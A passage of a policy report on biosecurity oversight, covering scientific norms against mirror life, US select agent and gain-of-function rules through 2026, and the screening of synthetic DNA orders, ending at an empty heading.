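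Scientific bodies have been more divided. Participants at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But the major scientific bodies had not declared one by February 2026, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US foreign-policy institute, recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

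Researchers writing for Think Global Health said that, to the best of their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nobody has inspected laboratories to confirm this, and scientists who still had that goal would now have a reason to keep quiet about it. But some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell, according to RAND's strategy on mirror life, as reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

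Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He also questioned the value of raising an alarm so far in advance. Mirror bacteria would find fewer usable nutrients in nature, though the technical report argues that some could still find enough to grow. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them, but the evidence that they could evade the immune system is weaker.

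The warning's supporters exposed it to such doubts when a non-profit they had founded asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that one participant thought it premature to identify ways of reducing the risk, and another said significant evidence was lacking. Ellington, despite his earlier skepticism, suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, and a mirror version would be an important step towards a mirror cell.

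Scientists disagree most about such intermediate steps. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not easily break them down, and a mirror ribosome could make them more cheaply. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into a living organism. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be a much harder test of the norm than a ban on finished mirror cells, because some researchers would have to give up their current projects, whereas science loses very little by not making the cells.

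### How far the example extends

Mirror life is good evidence that scientists can persuade one another to abandon a goal. The people who changed their minds had expertise, funding and professional reputations invested in it. The warning also seems to have influenced funders, and scientists cannot do much of this difficult, decade-long work without funding.

However, the circumstances were unusually favorable to restraint. Estimates at the time put the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away, so nobody gave up an imminent success. Few laboratories had the necessary skills. An escaped mirror bacterium could also kill its maker, so even a selfish scientist had a reason to hold back. Most dual-use research is closer to completion, involves more laboratories and has clearer benefits.

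Even here, the norm could weaken. Someone might reject the warning, believe the risks are controllable or want the organism as a weapon, according to RAND's strategy. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that further progress could increase the range of people able to try to make it, as BBC Science Focus reports. If each capable laboratory had a 1% chance of ignoring the norm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would ignore it would be about 18% with 20 laboratories and about 87% with 200. When one violation is enough to cause a disaster, the norm therefore protects less as more laboratories become capable, even if nearly all of them follow it.

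### Norms among the builders of biological design tools

Developers of biological design tools rely more on norms because fewer rules apply to them. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field.

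In March 2024, protein designers published a set of voluntary commitments, which more than 170 scientists eventually signed. Signatories promised, among other things, to evaluate the risks of their AI systems and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The second promise is more useful because it can be checked against a laboratory's invoices. But no one is responsible for checking them, and the scientists most likely to ignore such commitments probably don't sign them. Few biological AI tools have safeguards, which suggests that concern among leading designers has not spread far, although the commitments did not require safeguards in every tool.

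Some developers limit what the tool itself can do. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, and its partners released Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performs poorly on those viruses as a result. Unlike a pledge, this choice also affects users who do not share the developers' concerns. The limit is not permanent, because Evo 2 is an open-weight model that others can train further. Leaving out the data also protects little if the next developer includes it, and it makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses to make vaccines.

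Tiered access, which Guerra of RAND supports, would instead restrict the most sensitive data at their source. Developers without approval could not train on the data, whatever they believed about the risk. It works better for future data than for viral genomes that have been public for years.

It also conflicts with another professional norm, sharing data freely. Biologists have spent decades persuading one another to do so, and much of modern biology, including the design tools, depends on it. Researchers who object that restrictions slow open science are defending that norm. One participant in Greene's survey feared that the ideal of creating knowledge for everyone could be lost in "mazes of senseless bureaucracy". The objection is strongest for data that many honest users need and few attackers could exploit, and weaker for a small set of new measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous.

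### Colleagues who notice

A code of conduct will not stop a determined attacker, who may even sign it. Norms can affect such a person mainly through colleagues who accept them, notice that something is wrong and tell someone able to act.

Many review systems instead rely first on the scientist in charge of a project to recognize its dangers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that this fails if few scientists are aware of misuse, and that researchers who judge their own work have a conflict of interest. Someone who intends harm also has a reason to hide the danger. The article describes a University of Maryland research center's proposal to use independent reviewers with both scientific and security expertise.

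Colleagues may see an experiment that reviewers know only from what the scientist writes down. Suppose an insider works near five people, each with a 10% chance of noticing and reporting something. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 41%. If training raises each person's chance to 20%, it becomes about 67%. But colleagues take cues from one another, and five people who all admire the same senior scientist may together be little more likely than one person to report it. In the Soviet program, an extreme case, senior academicians promoted the weapons work themselves.

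Students, postdocs and technicians are usually best placed to notice misuse, because they share benches and freezers. In Greene's survey, only one of 24 such participants considered deliberate misuse as often as they thought a typical scientist should. People in these roles also have the most to lose by accusing a supervisor who will write their next reference. A named person outside the laboratory who can hear a concern in confidence is therefore more useful than a course on the history of biological weapons. Greene and colleagues recommend that training programs make sure scientists know whom to call and feel safe calling.

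Scientists also need to know what behavior to report, such as unexplained experiments or missing samples. Without that guidance, they can become suspicious of foreigners, as the 2007 survey hinted, or of awkward colleagues. Peer reporting also doesn't help against someone who works alone.

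## What oversight of dangerous research has achieved and cost

Legal oversight does not depend on colleagues speaking up. A regulator can refuse someone access to a pathogen before they have done anything wrong, and an inspector can arrive unannounced. The strictest such system in the United States is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly.

Congress built the program in stages. In 1996, concerned about how easily people could obtain dangerous microbes, it told the health department to draw up a list and regulate transfers, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act restricted who could access the listed agents, and a 2002 law led to rules on possession and use.

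### Registration, vetting and inspection

The list includes the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, ricin and several pathogens of livestock and crops. An organization that wants to keep any of these agents must tell the program which ones, which rooms they will be in, what work it will do with them and who will handle them. Inspectors visit before the program grants a registration, which the organization typically has to renew every three years. Every transfer needs advance approval, as do a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control.

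The FBI checks everyone who applies for access. Its "security risk assessment" is an electronic search of records for legal grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. Under the U.S. Code, officials can also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime or of knowing involvement with a terrorist organization. Approval lasts three years. Institutions that hold "Tier 1" agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, must also assess the suitability of their staff before and after they get access.

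A laboratory that seriously breaks the rules may be put on a corrective plan, lose its registration, or be investigated and fined. Criminal law also covers agents that are not on the list. The National Institutes of Health's summary *USA Patriot Act* explains that possessing any biological agent is a crime if its type or quantity has no reasonable peaceful justification. Police can therefore arrest someone before an attack, but they need evidence of what the agent was for.

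### What a year of records can reveal

In July 2026, the report for 2024 was still the newest annual report in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded the following:

| 2024 | Number | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organizations | 230 | 119 of them for Tier 1 agents |
| People with approved access at the end of the year | 8,902 | Mostly at universities and federal laboratories |
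| People refused access | 18 | The number was between 10 and 30 in every year from 2015 to 2023 |
| Inspections | 196 | The program suspended or revoked no registrations during the year |
| Reports of theft | 0 | Laboratories must report any theft immediately |
| Reports of loss | 9 | Eight were record-keeping problems, and one laboratory recovered the missing agent |
| Reports of release | 273 | Nobody fell ill |

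These figures measure compliance and accidents much better than deliberate misuse. Of the 18 refusals, seven were for unlawful presence in the country, six for convictions, three for illegal drug use, one for a pending indictment and one for a formal finding of mental incapacity. None of the recorded reasons was suspected terrorism. All 18 people may have been harmless, and someone with a clean record who intended harm would have passed. The check excludes people formally judged mentally unfit, but it cannot detect problems known only to a therapist, such as those of Bruce Ivins, the researcher the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters.

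The number of refusals may also understate the effect of vetting, since it leaves out people who never applied because they expected to fail. Nobody knows how many of these people there are, or whether any of them were dangerous.

If one approved person in 10,000 wanted to use a pathogen as a weapon, the program would have about one such person among its 8,902 approved people, and its annual figures would probably look the same as in a year with none. Inventories are less useful for detecting theft of microbes than of money or explosives because microbes multiply, so a report of no thefts means only that no laboratory noticed one.

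The term "release" includes a needlestick, an animal bite or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. These laboratories include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may not know what a sample contains until they have tested it. The figures help show where accidents happen but provide almost no information about intent.

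The smallest figures may be the most relevant to misuse. Two government inspectors general run confidential systems for anyone to report concerns about select agents, and since 2015 they have together received no more than five reports a year. Staff may have little to report or prefer to tell their employer, but they may also not know about the systems or not trust them. In 2024, the program referred 14 matters to the FBI, including the nine losses, a trespasser who did not reach the registered rooms and a suspicious email.

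According to the program, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no staff deaths and no reported illness among the public since 2003. That is a good safety record, but it is weak evidence about deliberate misuse because attacks are so rare.

The Federal Select Agent Program also depends on staff to inspect laboratories and write reports. It issued 197 final inspection reports in 2024, all within its target of 30 working days, and 164 in 2025, 88% of them on time. Inspectors tell laboratories about serious problems immediately, so these can be corrected even if the report is late, but the system would weaken if the number of inspections kept falling.

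Some facilities hold select agents without registering. According to WorkTraining, a training website, an official notice reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered facilities since 2003 (WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*). Many could be forgotten samples rather than secret stocks, but no inspector would have visited those facilities under the program until somebody reported the agents.

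### What the laws cost research

Many scientists feared that the new rules would discourage researchers from studying the pathogens society most needs to understand. *Pathogen Security* recounts an argument by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules could hinder work on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable to the weapons the rules are meant to prevent.

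The best-known attempt to measure how much oversight has hindered research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). It compares the papers published on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. For each pathogen, it counts the papers, their authors and the authors who were new to the field, and examines which organizations published together.

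They found no general exodus from the field. After 2002, the field as a whole grew, and more organizations collaborated on both pathogens. But Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that every $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only 3 afterwards, which raised the cost per paper from about $59,000 to $333,000. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports that the team estimated a two- to fivefold rise in costs across the research it studied, and that international collaboration faced new restrictions.

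The figures do not show that regulation caused the whole increase in cost per paper. If the number of anthrax papers rose while papers per dollar fell by more than four-fifths, funding must have grown more than fivefold. A field that receives so much new money so quickly will spend some of it on buildings, equipment and training, which may not lead to papers for years, if ever. Funders may also have run out of the most promising projects and begun to support weaker ones.

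The laws and much of the new money followed the same attacks, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects. A comparison with an unregulated microbe has the same problem if that microbe didn't attract similar funding. Comparing virulent anthrax with the weakened strains that the program exempts would be more informative, because biodefense funders had reasons to support both. The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of value, since one good vaccine may matter more than a hundred articles.

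Dias and colleagues therefore give good evidence that anthrax and Ebola research became less productive per dollar, and weaker evidence of how much the laws contributed. Their results may not apply to less famous pathogens. Generous funding could have hidden the burden of compliance in anthrax research, while a small laboratory studying an obscure livestock disease might have stopped its work. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organizations gave up their registrations. The three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean that their projects had ended or that the agents were no longer worth the paperwork. These withdrawals also have a security benefit, because they leave fewer places from which someone could steal a pathogen.

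The government has accepted that some of the burden was avoidable. The executive order that created Tier 1, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledges concern that poorly coordinated inspections and security rules could discourage research. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that some agencies, including the Defense Department, had added stricter requirements. Concentrating the toughest rules on the most dangerous agents was a sensible response, but having two agencies inspect the same freezer in different ways adds to a project's costs without necessarily adding much protection.

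### From a funding pause to a ban

The Select Agent Program mainly controls who can hold certain pathogens. It restricts only a few of the experiments that could make them more dangerous. Since 2012, the US government has tried to oversee such dual-use research largely through conditions on federal funding.

In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, often to learn how a virus might evolve. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after publishing guidance on reviewing proposals case by case. A broader policy followed in May 2024. As Batalis explains in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), it required scientists and their institutions to weigh a project's risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks, and required the funding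 agency to review the result.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered that the policy be revised or replaced. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, issued notices in May and June on how to carry out the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists them. The replacement did not appear until July 2026.

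Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government defines this research by outcome rather than by a list of pathogens. The prohibited outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines, drugs or detection, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. A project is covered if it could have serious consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving such an outcome. Agencies also may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

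Many projects will come close to qualifying as dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposal could qualify, and their institution must certify that the declaration is correct. If the proposal could qualify, a local committee of at least five experts assesses the risks, and a single federal panel then advises whether the work can go ahead without becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly becomes such research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

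The process still begins with scientists judging their own work. The federal panel may audit no more than 25% of the declarations that a project raises no concern, but the threat of losing five years of funding gives institutions a strong reason to check their own staff. The policy also requires annual training on dangerous research, which could help fill the training gap that Greene's survey found.

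No one will be able to measure the effects for some time. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension under Executive Order 14292 continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

Even if the policy works as intended, it will affect deliberate misuse mostly indirectly, because people planning an attack do not describe it in a grant application. If fewer laboratories make enhanced pathogens, there will be fewer for insiders to steal and fewer published results for others to copy. The Soviet weapons program followed American research closely, which suggests that having fewer results to copy could make a significant difference.

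### Where the policy draws the line for computer designs

AI makes it harder to decide when research becomes dangerous, since a scientist could design a new virus on a computer without handling a pathogen. The July policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the organism, but does not cover most computational work without such plans.

There are good practical reasons to draw the line there. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works, and many may not. A ban on computational work would also be hard to enforce, and it would affect many researchers who use the same methods to develop medicines.

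The policy counts information hazards among the serious consequences that make an experiment dangerous, but it does not prohibit a computer study that creates the same hazard. The drawback is that a researcher could publish a worrying design, and someone with private money could try to build it. Protection would then depend on supplier checks and laws on possession.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. A year later, it chose monitoring over a funding ban, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). An interagency group will follow the field and may notice when designs become reliable enough to justify stricter rules, but monitoring alone does not prevent anyone from publishing a design.

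### How researchers and officials judge the policy

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy groundbreaking and says it is the first to explicitly prohibit dangerous gain-of-function research.

Some critics of risky virology agree. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban on experiments like those that turned bird flu into a potential human pathogen. He also approves of case-by-case oversight for uncertain projects, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

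Other infectious disease and biosafety experts fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Experiments that change a virus can show which natural mutations health officials should watch for. The policy allows the development of essential medical products and offers a faster review in an emergency. But scientists usually need years of earlier work to be useful in an emergency, and some of that work may now be ineligible for funding.

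The two sides disagree mainly about how much society can learn only from such experiments. If safer methods, such as studying weakened viruses or samples from nature, would answer most of the same questions, society loses little from the ban.

There is also disagreement about definitions. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the move from a limited list of pathogens to an assessment of consequences. This closes a gap, since a modified microbe can be dangerous without being on any list. But a list is easy to apply. The new threshold for extra review is a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous result, which could mean 1% to one committee and 20% to another. Batalis had called in 2024 for a framework that defines concerning outcomes clearly and specifically. The July policy names the outcomes but leaves much of the judgment about likelihood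 and harm to scientists and reviewers.

That judgment will take time because institutions with federal life-science funding must assess all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, including projects nobody considers risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). A false certification could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government, so cautious administrators may send harmless projects for review or discourage them altogether. Experience with select agents suggests that the government should track these burdens from the start, before other changes in funding make them hard to isolate.

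### Research without federal money

The largest gap in US oversight is that most rules depend on federal funding. Batalis found this by mapping safeguards onto each step towards biological harm, from the first idea to release and spread. Of the research oversight mechanisms she reviewed, only the Select Agent Program bound laboratories regardless of who funded their work. The July 2026 policy narrows the gap but leaves much of it open.

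| US measure | What it involves | Work without federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Registration, staff vetting and inspection | Covered if the agent is on the list |
| NIH Guidelines | A local committee reviews work with engineered DNA or RNA | Generally not covered |
| July 2026 policy | A funding ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, and review of borderline work | Institutions that also receive federal life-science funds must identify and report it; others are only encouraged to adopt similar checks |
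| Federal biosafety manual | Recommended practices for handling microbes | Advice only |

The third row means that a university that receives federal grants must tell the government about privately funded gain-of-function research in its laboratories, but the policy does not prohibit that research. A company with no federal funding does not have to report such research, although ignoring the government's advice could count against the company in future applications. The November 2026 policy on buying synthetic DNA also applies only to recipients of federal money.

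Nobody knows how much research falls into the gap, because no agency collects that information. Most of it is probably ordinary commercial work. But the rules are weakest for the people most likely to hide something, because they have a reason to avoid federal grants. The Reedley laboratory, for example, was a private business.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that many of the laws and guidelines were responses to specific events, which helps explain why oversight is a patchwork. The White House acknowledges that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research throughout the country would require a new law, and a working group is to explore the options. NIH (2026) has proposed replacing its guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research. The policy would apply to more kinds of experiments,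 but a funder still has little power over laboratories that do not seek its funding.

Canada regulates work with pathogens regardless of who funds it. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in 2015, generally requires a license to work with human pathogens that pose more than a minimal risk, whether the laboratory belongs to a university, a company or a private individual. The Public Health Agency of Canada issues the licenses and inspects laboratories, and people who handle the most security-sensitive agents need a clearance. The law also covers common microbes such as *Salmonella*, which the Rajneeshees used in Oregon and which is not on the US list of select agents.

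Wider coverage means more laboratories to license and inspect, so Canada varies its requirements with the risk. As with the US rules, it would be hard to show that wider coverage has reduced misuse, but it lets officials who find pathogens in a warehouse ask for a license without first establishing that the vials contain select agents or that somebody meant to cause harm. A person who plans an attack may never apply for a license, so Canada also depends on suppliers and neighbors to notice suspicious activity at sites that inspectors have no reason to visit.

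## Checks on orders of synthetic DNA

Someone who never applies for a license may still have to order DNA. Biologists seldom make long stretches of it themselves. They send the sequence as a text file to a supplier, who makes the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening checks the order before the supplier makes the molecule. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) regards this as the last chance to stop a dangerous molecule before it exists.

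### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first checks the sequence of the DNA that the customer ordered. DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as a string of letters. Software compares the customer's string with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any "sequence of concern". Many flags are false alarms, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives.

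The supplier also checks who is buying. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when software flags an order at companies like his, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A gene from a dangerous virus is an ordinary purchase for a vaccine laboratory but an alarming one for a private buyer who cannot explain it, and a supplier that looked only at the sequence could not tell the two orders apart.

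Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order and, if it still has doubts, reports it. The record lets investigators trace the order after an attack, which may deter a cautious buyer. Aum Shinrikyo apparently avoided legitimate culture collections for this reason. A report warns others. Without one, a buyer whom one company turns down can try the next, and nobody else learns of the first attempt.

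### What AI adds to the problem

A sequence from an AI model is only text until someone makes the molecule. A supplier can check the order at that point, whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight model or a biological design tool.

AI may also make the check less reliable. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack points out that AI helps scientists create sequences less obviously related to anything in nature. Some of these could keep a dangerous function without resembling a known threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that current tools might not detect some new AI-designed sequences of concern.

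A sequence that differs a great deal from the original may no longer work, which limits the danger. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many of the designs that would probably work get past the software. Counting every design it misses would exaggerate the problem.

### What two tests found

MIT researchers found that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped an order that screening should have stopped. A Microsoft-led study found that after developers fixed their screening software, it detected about 97% of the AI-designed variants most likely to remain harmful.

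The MIT result is more worrying because it concerns what companies did. It dates from before any US rule required screening, and suppliers may have improved since, but 36 out of 38 is too many to blame on a few careless firms. The Microsoft result concerns only software, which doesn't help if a supplier doesn't run it or a busy employee accepts a weak explanation for a flagged order. The Microsoft result does show that developers can fix a weakness once someone has looked for it, although future design tools may create new ones.

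*Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (Mackelprang, Rivera and Klonowski, 2025) reports on screening workshops held by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research partnership, and reproduces a draft NIST guide for suppliers. Workshops help companies agree on good procedures, but suppliers also need regular testing, because only test orders can establish whether they follow those procedures.

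Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, aims to have 90% of suppliers correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). In the MIT test, about 5% of suppliers refused.

### An honor system

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily, and how US practice then developed through a series of reactions by companies and the government.

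The main result was the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common protocol for checking both sequences and customers. Its members hold about 80% of the world market, according to a long-standing estimate. Nobody outside the group can enforce the protocol, and Gammack, whose company takes part in this system, calls it "largely an honor system".

He also explains why relying on honor may not be enough. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it can win the order. The pressure to skip screening has grown as DNA has become cheaper. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the cost of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays more or less fixed,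 because a highly paid employee has to spend time on any near match.

Suppose a supplier flags 2% of its orders and each review costs $200 in staff time. Screening then adds an average of $4 per order, which is less than 1% of a $500 order but 8% of a $50 one. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how, as prices fall, a cost that companies once absorbed easily can become a reason to screen less carefully.

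Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders, so that screening would bring in customers instead of driving them away. The US government took years to adopt the idea.

### The framework that never settled in

In October 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. Nucleic acids include DNA and its close relative RNA. The voluntary guidance set baseline standards for how suppliers screen orders, screen recipients and keep records. It also advised people who use synthetic DNA or pass it on.

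On April 29, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made it a condition of federal life-science funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that follow a screening framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The framework defined suppliers broadly. Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists cloud labs, contract research organizations and universities' own synthesis facilities as suppliers if they make and distribute DNA as a service.

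The framework relied on self-certification, which required a supplier to state on its website, or to its customers and their funding agency, that it complied. After the MIT result, such a statement was weak evidence of compliance.

The framework was not in place long enough for anyone to judge it. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292, which also suspended some gain-of-function research, told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that the order left the framework's status uncertain without strengthening oversight. Suppliers deciding whether to invest in better software could not tell which rules they would have to meet.

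Some of the framework's deadlines remained in place. Ram wrote on October 2, 2026 that the standard was due to change on October 13. Suppliers would then have to identify sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Officials had promised to issue guidance on applying this test by then, but had not done so. About three weeks after the October 13 deadline, a new policy replaced the whole framework.

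### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the new policy, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5. The most detailed account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that campaigns for stronger rules.

Like the framework, the policy applies to organizations that receive federal life-science funding, including those that receive it through another grantee. These organizations may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". To be certified, a supplier must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

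| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides at first, with changes due in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, and screening by a service that NIST has verified |
| New benchtop synthesizers | Built-in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |
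| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

The biggest improvement is that NIST will verify screening by trying to get past the checks of both screeners and suppliers. It will also write the standards and maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*. If NIST publishes overall results, the tests would also show whether suppliers do better now than they did in the MIT study.

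A gap in a single official list could also cause every certified supplier to miss the same dangerous orders. Suppliers would reduce this risk by adding their own checks.

An institution that breaks the policy's rules can lose its funding immediately and be denied new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also treat a false claim of compliance as fraud. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, because a purchasing office can block an uncertified supplier more easily than a biosafety officer can persuade 300 laboratories to avoid it.

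The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. NIST had a program on screening standards before the policy appeared, but its new duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time for so much work. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the requirement or certify suppliers it has not properly tested.

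### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

No supplier sees what a buyer makes on a benchtop synthesizer. The 2024 framework called for manufacturers to build screening into the machines by October 13, 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). Under the new policy, a machine must get a verified screener's permission before each job. It may work offline only to a limited extent and under NIST-verified conditions.

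This effectively turns the sale of a machine into a continuing relationship with a screening service, which scientists may dislike. A laboratory that bought a synthesizer to work faster now depends on an outside service, and a company may hesitate to send it unpublished designs. Screening inside the machine would avoid both problems if it worked well enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a startup, Radical Numerics, which says its AI model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. NIST's tests would be a good way to check such claims.

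The rules cover only new synthesizers. Gronvall notes that many older ones are already in use and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Old machines will eventually wear out, but a laboratory has little reason to give up a working one early unless someone pays it to.

Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to their plan for 2030, but say that, as far as they can tell, no one is working on them full-time.

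### The arithmetic of coverage

The most important limit of the November policy is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that also serve customers the policy covers may decide to screen everybody, since one procedure is simpler than two, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to start screening.

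Getting more suppliers to screen orders can stop more dangerous orders than improving the screening software. Suppose screening catches 95% of the dangerous orders it checks, and suppliers with 80% of the market use it. If dangerous orders are spread randomly across the market, screening stops 76% of them (0.95 × 0.80). Raising the catch rate to 99% would increase that to 79%, while extending the original screening to 95% of the market would increase it to 90%.

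But screening does not stop a buyer who deliberately picks a supplier that doesn't check orders. If half of all buyers with bad intentions do this and the rest choose suppliers at random, the share of attempts that screening stops falls from 76% to 38%.

The consortium's estimated 80% share is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because it measures sales rather than the number of companies. The remaining 20% could be ten small suppliers with 2% of the market each, and a buyer could order from any of them. Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers. This is a better measure here because it counts companies.

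Sentinel Bio also wants to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers might let an order through, an approach it calls "strategic ambiguity". In the example, the aim is to keep the result near 76% by making it hard to choose an unchecked supplier on purpose. Certification reduces this ambiguity because universities have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone with the same information can tell which are not, though an uncertified company may still screen. Ambiguity also protects lax suppliers from criticism by journalists and customers. A rule that covered every supplier would make the ambiguity largely unnecessary.

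### The campaign for a law

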